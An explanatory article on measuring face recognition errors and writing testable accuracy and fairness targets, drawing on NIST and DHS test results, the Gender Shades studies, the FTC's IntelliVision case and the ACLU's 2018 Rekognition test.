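# Measurable accuracy and fairness targets for a face recognition service

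## How face recognition decides and the errors it can make

Face recognition compares images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces use it to identify people. Research began in the 1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had people mark facial landmarks on photographs by hand. Since 2014 the industry has largely switched to neural networks trained on very large photo collections. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes this history.

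An organisation that builds or buys a face recognition service has to say how well it must work. A limit on a specific error for specific groups of people, with a test to check that the service meets it, is more useful than a request for something "highly accurate and fair to everyone". This is because the service makes several kinds of error, which hurt different people, and changing a setting to reduce one kind increases another.

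### From a photograph to a decision

When a bank customer signs in to an app with a picture of her face, the service must decide whether it shows the same woman as the photograph the bank has from the day she opened her account. A face recognition algorithm does this with a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator.

The detector finds the face in the new picture, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to a square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Single hairs and skin pores disappear at that size, so the software works with far less detail than a forensic examiner who compares two large prints.

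The feature extractor is the neural network that converts the small square into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template. ArcFace, an open-source model that researchers often use, produces 512 numbers (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*). The network's developers trained it on photographs labelled by identity until pictures of the same person gave similar lists and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones. The trained network also works on people whose pictures it has never processed, which usually includes this customer.

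The comparator takes the two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score. ArcFace treats each template as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score is at or above a threshold, the service declares a match and lets the customer in. A face check always needs a threshold because no two photographs of a face are identical, whereas a password check can require an exact copy.

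Each developer picks its own scale for the score. Many use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and the National Academies also list 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Nor does a low score prove that they show different people, since a badly blurred photograph of the right person also scores low. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest public tests of these algorithms, warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that threshold values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. A contract that requires "a threshold of 0.8" therefore sets no definite standard, and a software update can change the effect of that threshold.

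### Checking one identity and searching many

The bank customer claims to be a particular person, and the service compares her face with that person's photograph. This is verification, or 1:1 matching. In identification, or 1:N matching, nobody has to claim an identity, and the service searches for a face in a gallery of N enrolled people. A casino can use identification to look for banned gamblers among its visitors, and an airline can use it to board passengers without looking at their passes.

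An identification search can run with or without a threshold. The airline's system needs one because no member of staff reviews each result. Police investigators have traditionally searched without one. Their systems return a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps fifty, for a person to review. They return that many even when the wanted person is not in the gallery, so every search produces false candidates. The quality of the result then depends on the reviewer, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites evidence that people do this task poorly.

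### Counting the errors

Testers measure errors on pictures of people whose identity they already know. A mated comparison uses two images of the same person, and a non-mated comparison uses images of two different people.

| Rate | What the tester counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Non-mated comparisons that score at or above the threshold | All non-mated comparisons |
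| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Mated comparisons that score below the threshold | All mated comparisons |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people outside the gallery that still return somebody | All searches for people outside the gallery |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them | All searches for people in the gallery |

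The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) measure errors in verification, while the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and false negative identification rate (FNIR) measure errors in identification. FPIR counts a search that returns five strangers as one error, the same as a search that returns one. It rises as the gallery grows, unless the owner raises the threshold or the algorithm compensates.

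The false match rate depends heavily on which strangers the tester pairs up. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results by demographic group, every non-mated pair shows two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, so they give a higher and more realistic rate. In 2017 Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock somebody else's iPhone X with Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000. Soon afterwards, as Pangelinan and colleagues recount, some Chinese users reported that their phones opened for other people. Apple's estimate and these reports can both be true, because the average rate over random pairs can be tiny while the rate among people who resemble one another is much larger.

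### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tester runs ten mated and ten non-mated comparisons and gets these invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|
| Mated (same person) | 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 |
| Non-mated (different people) | 0.64, 0.57, 0.48, 0.43, 0.37, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.09 |

The two rows overlap. The mated pair at 0.41 might include a badly lit photograph, and the non-mated pair at 0.64 might show two sisters. No threshold separates the rows completely, so the owner of the service has to choose which mistakes to accept:

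| Threshold | FNMR | FMR | Errors in all 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 |

The last column shows why "accuracy" is a poor target. The service gets 17 of 20 comparisons right, or 85 per cent, at both 0.50 and 0.60. But it lets in twice as many strangers at 0.50, and turns away twice as many genuine customers at 0.60. The accuracy figure would also change if the tester added more non-mated pairs, even if the software stayed the same.

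An operating point is a threshold together with the error rates it produces, and one rate means little without the other. Testers therefore usually fix the FMR and then compare the FNMR. Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute did this in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), testing a commercial system on computer-generated faces. He set the threshold separately for each kind of image so that the FMR was always 1 in 1,000. The system then missed 13.2 per cent of mated pairs on everyday scenes of good quality, 17.1 per cent on stills made to look like security camera footage, and 44.0 per cent on simulated video. Because the FNMR varies this much with the type of image, it should be reported with a description of the images used. Headline accuracy figures need similar context. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms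 of 2023 return the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches against 12 million police mugshots. That figure covers only people who are in the gallery and were photographed under nearly ideal conditions, so it does not show how often the algorithms raise false alarms about people who are not in the gallery.

Most services apply one fixed threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it for each person. Scores tend to be higher for some groups than for others, partly because of the photographs developers use to train the models, so a single threshold can give two groups different operating points. Testers call a difference in an error rate between demographic groups "differential performance". NIST avoids calling it "bias" because that word already has several meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

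### When there is no score at all

Some attempts never reach the comparator. The camera may take no usable picture, or the detector may find no face in it. Testers call this a failure to acquire, and when it prevents somebody from registering in the first place, a failure to enrol. For the customer it feels the same as a false non-match, but an FNMR leaves it out, because an FNMR counts only comparisons that produced a score. For a single attempt, the chance that the service turns away a genuine user is

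FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

where FTA is the share of attempts that fail at acquisition. With an FTA of 4 per cent and an FNMR of 1 per cent, the service turns away almost 5 per cent of genuine users. A supplier who advertises the 1 per cent has left out four rejections in five.

The choice and settings of a face detector can remove many difficult images from an accuracy test. In the study by Geradts, a widely used detector found no face in 14.9 per cent of the images, and adding a second detector cut that to 3.4 per cent. The commercial system failed on 22 per cent at its default setting, mostly on small faces in security footage, and on 3.3 per cent after a change to one parameter. Anyone who had computed error rates on the remaining images at the default setting would have unknowingly excluded most of the difficult ones.

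Acquisition can also fail more often for some people than for others. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) studied this for the US Department of Homeland Security in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*. In some realistic scenarios, systems with older detectors found the faces of 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned subjects and about 76 per cent of darker-skinned ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Tests on curated images can miss such a serious fault. The gap did not appear when the researchers ran the open-source software on a more carefully curated set of images, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*.

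Choosing the right fix for an error depends on knowing which component caused it. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* describes a prototype airport lane tested by the US Transportation Security Administration. Matching worked well, but the check for a face in the picture was right only 88 to 97 per cent of the time, and its accuracy varied with skin tone, race, gender and age. Retraining the matching model would not have fixed this problem. The agency added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds.

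### Attempts and transactions

FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons, but a customer whose first try fails usually tries again. The whole sequence, from the first attempt to a final yes or no, is called a transaction. International standards reserve two other terms for transactions. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions with a false identity claim that are accepted, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of transactions with a true claim that are rejected.

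If a service has an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and allows three attempts, the chance that an impostor gets through at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they are not quite. The same face comes back each time, so a stranger who looks nothing like the account holder will go on failing, and the true rate lies somewhere between 1 and 3 in 10,000. Retries help genuine users for the same reason that they help impostors. An FNMR of 5 per cent would shrink to about 1 in 8,000 over three independent attempts. Here the assumption is badly wrong whenever the cause persists, as it does with a ten-year-old reference photograph or a dark hallway.

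A target must therefore specify what it counts. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules under which an industry body certifies fingerprint and face readers, sets its limits per transaction. Its FRR includes transactions in which every attempt failed at acquisition, but its FAR excludes acquisition failures. The document also notes that a finished device may allow five transactions before it falls back to a PIN, which further increases an impostor's chances. The FAR covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face. Attacks using printed photographs or masks are tested separately.

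### Who pays for each error

In the banking app, a false non-match affects the genuine customer. Most people can solve the problem by trying again or typing a password, but someone whom the service rejects every time is effectively excluded. A false match affects the account holder, who may not know about it because the person in front of the camera benefits from the error.

In identification, false positives can harm people who are not on the watchlist. NIST gives the example of a football stadium, where tens of thousands of people pass the cameras in a day and almost none are on the list. With 20,000 visitors and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 1,000, the system flags about 20 innocent people. If it also correctly flags two listed people, about 20 of 22 alerts are wrong, and each wrong alert can lead to a search or an eviction. The US Federal Trade Commission found that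 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had produced thousands of false positive matches, and in 2023 it barred the company from using such technology for five years.

Some errors can help the person in the picture. A man who is refused a visa and applies again under a second name benefits when the search misses him, while the state is harmed. So whether a higher error rate disadvantages a group depends on the type of error and on what the service does with the result.

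### Recognition is not face analysis

Many public arguments about bias in face recognition rest on tests of face analysis software. That software has a built-in set of possible answers and estimates an attribute of a person, such as sex, age or mood, from a single picture. Face recognition instead compares two templates and does not sort people into categories.

The best-known study in the debate, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. One program mislabelled 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Press coverage mostly presented this as a finding about face recognition, under headlines such as "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". The US Government Accountability Office has also used "facial recognition technology" loosely, to include detection and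 analysis. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST split its test programme into separate tracks for recognition and analysis in 2023.

Mislabelling a person's sex is neither a false match nor a false non-match, and the 34.7 per cent figure cannot be converted into a rate for either. However, Grother and colleagues tested 189 recognition algorithms on photographs of 8.49 million people and found similar differences in most of them, especially in false matches.

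## What tests have found about errors across groups

Most arguments about errors across groups still start from NIST's 2019 study. Grother and colleagues used 18.27 million photographs from four collections that US agencies already held: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. The first three collections follow photographic standards, but the border pictures do not, because there is little time or control over the surroundings at a crossing.

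The algorithms came from 99 developers, mostly companies, and the testers ran them as delivered. The mugshots had race labels, but the other collections recorded only country of birth. For those, the testers used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race.

They also used one threshold per algorithm for everybody, as nearly all real services do, and reported both error rates for each group at that threshold. Many academic studies had instead fixed the false match rate and compared only the false non-match rates. That method hides differences in false match rates, and those turned out to be the large differences.

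### Large gaps in false matches, small gaps in false non-matches

False match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the application portraits, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest rates and people born in Eastern Europe the lowest. South Asians and Central Americans had rates in between, closer to the highest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. With most algorithms, women had two to five times the false match rate of men. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

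Some algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. So East Asian faces are not inherently harder for software to tell apart. The photographs that a developer trains on probably matter, although Grother and colleagues did not test for causes.

False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. They varied much more between algorithms, from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. In the mugshots, Asians and American Indians had the highest rates and black people had the lowest, but in the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates, especially older people. The mugshot result may reflect ageing rather than race, because faces change with age and the groups may have differed in how many years passed between photographs.

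### Why the two errors behave differently

Anything that spoils either picture can cause a false non-match, and some faults affect certain people more than others. NIST's examples are dark skin in poor light, fair skin in too much light, and very tall or very short people photographed at an angle because nobody adjusted the camera. The police had designed their mugshot set-up to produce good pictures of people of all races, and black people had no disadvantage in those pictures. False non-matches were so rare with the application portraits that Grother and colleagues found it difficult to measure any gap between groups.

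Better photography does not prevent false matches, because different people, such as sisters, can look alike even in sharp portraits. A model trained on few faces from some group may also give higher similarity scores to all pairs of strangers within that group.

A group's mated scores can rise along with its non-mated scores. Grother and colleagues cite a test in which the Florida Institute of Technology and its partners ran four algorithms on US mugshots. African Americans had more false matches and fewer false non-matches than white people. A shop owner who looked only at the false non-match rate would conclude that such a system worked better for African Americans, even though it would be more likely to match an innocent African American customer to a watchlist than an innocent white one.

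Some critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it does not have images with every kind of defect, but answers that false match gaps appear even in well-controlled portraits. Bad cameras therefore can't be the only cause of the gaps. Poorer, more realistic pictures might widen or narrow them, depending on the algorithm, and nobody fully understands when each happens.

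Patrick Grother, who leads this work at NIST, showed in a June 2026 talk that very small images can cause false matches as well as false non-matches (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*). Images of two strangers can get a high similarity score when the faces are as small as 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head to one side raised both error rates. This matters for security cameras, which often record small faces from the side.

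Image quality has also become a less reliable predictor of matching failures as the software has improved. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor quality score did not always predict a failure.

### Tests of complete systems

NIST tests software on stored photographs, so its tests leave out what happens when a person stands in front of a camera. The Department of Homeland Security covers this with scenario tests, in which volunteers use complete commercial systems in a mock-up of a real setting.

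For a 2019 study, Cynthia Cook, John Howard and colleagues had 363 volunteers use eleven commercial systems. They estimated how much light each person's skin reflects and recorded sex, age, height, eyewear and self-reported race. People with darker skin had slower transactions and lower mated scores, which make a false non-match more likely. Skin reflectance predicted these effects better than race did. The effect on scores was smaller in the more accurate systems and almost disappeared in the best.

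The same volunteers used all eleven systems, so differences between the people cannot explain why the effect was large in some systems and tiny in others. The cameras and software must account for much of the variation. A scenario test with 363 people, however, is too small to measure a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 in each of many small groups. NIST's tests can measure it because they use millions of photographs, so the two kinds of test suit different errors.

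According to Grother and colleagues, other work for the department found that a leading commercial algorithm's false match rate was about 100 times higher for pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race than for strangers paired at random.

The department's later tests include the 2025 study of face detectors by Cook, Cuffney and colleagues. It is now testing remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves and their documents at home. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department is extending these tests to forged faces and documents made with AI.

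### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Grother and colleagues noted that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to lower their overall false non-match rates. The developers had little reason to equalise false match rates across groups, so NIST planned to publish results that would push them to do so.

NIST's running table now sorts people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, it lists the false match rates of the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and the best and worst false non-match rates by region of birth. NIST computes these rates by comparing medium-quality airport entry photographs with good reference portraits.

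Much of NIST's 2022 draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429), discusses formulas for expressing the gaps in error rates between groups as a single number. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the gaps had shrunk since 2019, but it was difficult to measure by how much.

Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, describes the best-known example from that report. At a threshold that gives Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000, Nigerian women aged 65 and over have a rate of about 1 in 35, which is about 700 times as high.

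Grother's 2026 talk includes a similar example from an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Its threshold gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. These are the rates for three groups at that threshold:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

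The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 220. The two examples use different algorithms and different age bands for the men, so the drop from 700 to 220 is not evidence of progress. Both examples also pick out extreme groups. Among men aged 20 to 35, the same Innovatrics algorithm had false match rates of about 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaians, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnamese, 1 in 2,600 for Mexicans and 1 in 3,700 for Indians. When it compared a Polish man with a Nigerian man, it declared a match at most about once in a million comparisons, so nearly all the risk of a false match comes from people of the same origin.

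High overall accuracy does not remove the gaps either. Grother presented a December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company Cloudwalk as the most accurate. At the same overall rate of 3 in 100,000, its worst group still had a false match rate of about 1 in 150.

Age also affects error rates among people under 20. NIST slides from 2022 describe a test in which an algorithm from Canon searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. The testers set the threshold so that searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the gallery returned a match 1 time in 1,000. At that threshold, the rate was about 9 in 1,000 for women of the same age, about 11 in 1,000 for boys aged 12 to 15, and about 30 in 1,000 for girls aged 12 to 15.

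### Thirty-eight algorithms on the same search

The most useful recent comparison is an identification test by NIST. It searched a gallery of 349,746 adults photographed at border crossings for matches to 858,098 good portraits from application offices, according to NIST's explanation of the leaderboard, updated in December 2025. Only some of the people in the portraits were in the gallery.

For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned someone. It used the same threshold for everyone else. NIST charted the results for 38 algorithms as powers of ten, which the table below converts into rounded percentages. Each percentage is the share of searches that wrongly returned a woman from the same region as the woman in the portrait.

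| Women born in | Number in gallery | Lowest of 38 algorithms | Middle of the range | Highest of 38 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 0.2% (fixed) | 0.2% (fixed) | 0.2% (fixed) |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 0.1% | 4% | 13% |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 0.1% | 6% | 25% |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 0.06% | 8% | 40% |

At a threshold that produces few false alarms for Eastern European women, a typical algorithm raises a false alarm for one in twelve East Asian women searched, and the worst algorithm does so for two in five.

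Part of the gap arises because the gallery holds more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false alarm. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that group in the gallery roughly corrects for this. The typical gap for East Asian women then falls from 40 times to about 12 times. For West African women it grows from 20 times to about 50 times, because few of them are in the gallery. For this reason, NIST warns that the raw percentages do not apply to other galleries. A service in Lagos, for example, would enrol many more West African women, so its false alarms would rise.

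The algorithms also differ widely. One gives the lowest rate for every group in the table except Eastern European women, whose rate NIST fixed. Its highest rate, about 0.5 per cent, is for Eastern European men. Another raises false alarms for about 0.25 per cent of East Asian women but about 5 per cent of South Asian women. A developer can remove the gap for one group and leave a large gap for another, so a buyer has to check every group that will use the service.

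NIST continues to update its verification results. The leading algorithms had changed by September 2026, but the gaps between groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested the labelling of sex rather than face recognition, so it matters more to the history of this debate than as current evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

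In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent.

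The companies named in the first study did much better than the two it left out. This is weak evidence, because there were only five companies and the named ones may have been planning updates anyway. But it suggests that publishing a named supplier's error rate for a specific group can lead the supplier to reduce it. The first study's figures describe programs that their makers replaced years ago, so they should not appear in a discussion of a face recognition service today.

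### The industry's reply

Trade groups responded to the 2019 study by pointing out that the error rates are so low that a rate ten times higher can still be small. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any sex or racial group in the mugshots. In one of its examples, the rate was 0.1 per cent for black women, 0.025 per cent for black men and 0.01 per cent for white men.

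*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), emphasises that some highly accurate identification algorithms had differences in false positives between groups that were too small for NIST to detect. It adds that most algorithms missed black men less often than white men.

The argument about small rates works fairly well for verification. If a black woman steals the phone of another black woman of about the same age, a false match rate of 0.1 per cent gives her about 1 chance in 1,000 of unlocking it per attempt. That is ten times the chance a white man would have with the phone of another white man of about his age. The difference in security is real, but most owners will never meet a thief who matches them this closely.

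It works badly for identification, because every search compares a face with the whole gallery. If an algorithm makes N separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When a gallery holds 1,000 people from the same group as the person searched, the white men's false match rate of 0.01 per cent raises a false alarm in about 10 per cent of searches. The black women's rate of 0.1 per cent raises one in about 63 per cent. Both rates are far below the 1 per cent line that the association uses, yet a system with the black women's rate would be of little use. An owner could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

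In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If the gallery's owner searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in it, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men trigger a false alarm. Women make up a fifth of the gallery but receive about 96 per cent of the false alarms.

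ITIF's point is stronger because it concerns particular algorithms. In 2019 Grother and colleagues named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as developers whose identification algorithms had stable false positive rates across groups. These rates also stayed about the same as the gallery grew, so the formula above does not describe them. In 2022 Idemia announced that one of its verification algorithms had nearly identical false match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports this as the company's own reading of NIST's results.

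ITIF's remark about black men is true but inconclusive. Tests by the Florida Institute of Technology show that an algorithm can miss African Americans less often because it generally gives them higher scores, which also produce more false matches.

Face recognition has become far more accurate, as the industry says, but mainly at finding people who are in the gallery being searched, where the gaps between groups were already small. Grother put his 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs of himself. Algorithms from 2026 returned the right entry first, with a high score, even for a 2014 picture with his head turned 90 degrees.

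When the people searched for are not in the gallery, at least one of the 38 algorithms compared keeps every group's false alarm rate within about three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps between groups are avoidable. Most of the others raise false alarms for East Asian, South Asian and West African women at ten or more times the Eastern European rate. Because algorithms differ this much, a buyer can't judge the one on offer by the best results, and needs its own rates for each group at the threshold the service will use.

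## What makes a target vague, and how disputes about unfairness follow

A buyer who wants error rates for each group has to ask for them in terms that can be tested. "99% accurate and unbiased" is too vague, even though it contains a number. In a test with 99 non-mated comparisons for every mated one, a program that never declares a match is 99% accurate and treats everyone alike, but no customer can log in with it.

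### The parts of a measurable target

A target is measurable if two testers working independently would agree on whether a service had met it. Such a target needs six parts. For each part, the table shows what the phrase leaves open and what a bank might write for its app. The bank's numbers are invented.

| Part | Left open by "99% accurate and unbiased" | A measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Which error | Whether the 99 per cent concerns false matches, false non-matches or a mixture | FNMR, and FMR between strangers of the same group |
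| Threshold | Whether the supplier tests at one setting and delivers another | The setting in the released version, the same for everyone |
| For whom | Which groups "unbiased" covers | Women and men, in each of five age bands and four regions of origin |
| Data | Whether the pictures are passport portraits or dim selfies | Selfies from customers' own phones, compared with identity photographs |
| Limit and margin | Any limit for a single group, and any allowance for chance | FNMR of at most 2 per cent and FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 in every group, with 95 per cent confidence |
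| Failure | What follows from a bad result | If one group fails, the bank does not release the version |

The margin is there because a weak service can score well by chance. If a tester runs 200 mated comparisons for one group and two fail, the measured FNMR is 1 per cent. A service with a true rate of 3 per cent would do at least that well in about 6 of every 100 such tests.

Suppliers can come close to this standard when they report results. *Rekognition face matching*, published by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the version of the service current in October 2024. An outside laboratory, iBeta, tested it at a threshold of 95 on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. The highest FNMR in any group was about 1 in 3,550, and the highest FMR was about 1 in 830,000. A buyer can tell which errors iBeta counted, at what threshold, for which groups and on what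 sort of picture, but not how many people took part. The groups also leave out age and region of birth, which made a large difference in NIST's tests. The pictures were sharp and well lit, so a customer with a doorway camera should expect worse results. For this reason, Amazon advises customers to test on their own images.

### An overall rate can hide a group

Suppose the bank asks only for an overall FNMR of 1 per cent. It tests the service with one comparison for each of 100,000 customers, 5,000 of whom belong to a group that the model handles badly.

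| Customers | Number | FNMR | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 0.84% | 798 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.0% | 998 |

The service meets the target, yet it rejects people in the small group almost five times as often as everyone else. It could do far worse and still pass. If a group makes up a share s of the users and the overall limit is r, the group's own rate can be as high as

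r / s

as long as nobody else is ever rejected. Here that is 1 per cent divided by 0.05, or 20 per cent. The smaller the group, the less an overall limit protects it.

An overall target also affects where the developer directs its effort. Cutting the majority's FNMR from 0.84 to 0.63 per cent would prevent about 200 rejections, which would count as much towards the target as ending every rejection in the small group.

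With false matches, averaging hides even more. If the tester pairs strangers at random, both people come from the small group in only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of the pairs. Suppose the FMR is 1 in 1,000 for those pairs and 1 in 100,000 for all others. The overall rate is then

0.0025 × 0.001 + 0.9975 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000125

or 1.25 in 100,000. A hundredfold gap has raised the overall rate by a quarter, which a tester could easily put down to chance.

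A dispute starts when somebody from a small group complains of unfair treatment and a bank replies that its overall error rate is 1 per cent. The reply is true but does not show how often the service fails for that group. If the bank never split its results by group, it cannot give that figure.

### Advertising what nobody tested

Between late 2018 and early 2024 IntelliVision, a Californian company, advertised its software on its website as having "zero gender or racial bias". Home security panels use the software to recognise residents' faces and let them in. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of misleading its customers.

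According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in December 2023 none of its algorithms ranked in NIST's top 100 on false non-matches. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support either claim. It had also advertised training on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures made by software.

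IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the settlement final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not claim that its software is accurate or free of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. The commission defines this as testing that

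- draws on the expertise of professionals in the field,
- has qualified people to conduct and evaluate it objectively, and
- uses methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable.

The company must also keep records of each test, including the date, the method, the results, the number and source of the images and of the people in them, and any alterations to the images. It must also record any demographic and skin tone information it collected, along with anything that contradicts the results. Each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the case.

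The order sets no error limit and does not define bias. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) explained the missing definition. He wrote that unequal error rates are one possible meaning of "bias" and not necessarily the best. Others might look at the developers' intentions, or at how much care they took to avoid gaps in training. He declined to choose between these meanings. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view the company had to be able to support every reasonable reading, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

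The clearest legal disadvantage of vagueness in the IntelliVision case is that a company that advertises "zero bias" may have to prove several statements, while one that advertises "an FNMR below 1 per cent for women and for men on our test set" has to prove only that statement. The FTC also objected to IntelliVision's claim of "millions of faces", which is fairly precise, because it was false.

### When outsiders choose the measure

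In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent $12.33 testing Rekognition, an Amazon service that some American police forces were then using. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the method. The ACLU built a gallery from 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, at Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80 per cent. Rekognition matched 28 members to somebody else's arrest photograph. Nearly 40 per cent of those 28 were people of colour, who held 20 per cent of the seats in Congress.

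The service falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, including about 10 per cent of the members of colour and about 4 per cent of the others. If it had been equally likely to err on everyone, chance would have produced a split this uneven only once or twice in 100 tests. The gap was therefore probably real, but 28 errors are too few to measure its size, which also depends on who was in the arrest photographs.

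Amazon objected to the 80 per cent threshold. In a statement printed in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company called it acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and said that it guided police to use at least 95 per cent. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, then recommended 99 per cent in a post excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The ACLU replied that Rekognition had one default for all purposes, and that Amazon's website showed a setting of 80 per cent for verifying people by their faces.

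*About-Face*, a later timeline of Amazon's advice by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that an earlier Amazon blog post written with a police client had used a minimum score of 85. Early in 2019, Gizmodo journalists found that a police client was using no minimum. Its system returned the five most similar faces however low their scores, an arrangement Amazon had helped to design. Amazon managers first defended this, and the company then went back to recommending 99.

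The numbers in this dispute (80, 85, 95 and 99) are all thresholds, not error rates. The meaning of the scale was also unclear. Amazon's 2018 statement described it as the likelihood that the service had found a match, but its 2024 description calls it a similarity score. The ACLU measured what a buyer would get with the default settings, while Amazon described what a buyer would get by following its latest advice. Amazon had not published a limit on false matches in police searches that specified the setting and the kind of photograph it applied to, so there was no way to tell which test counted.

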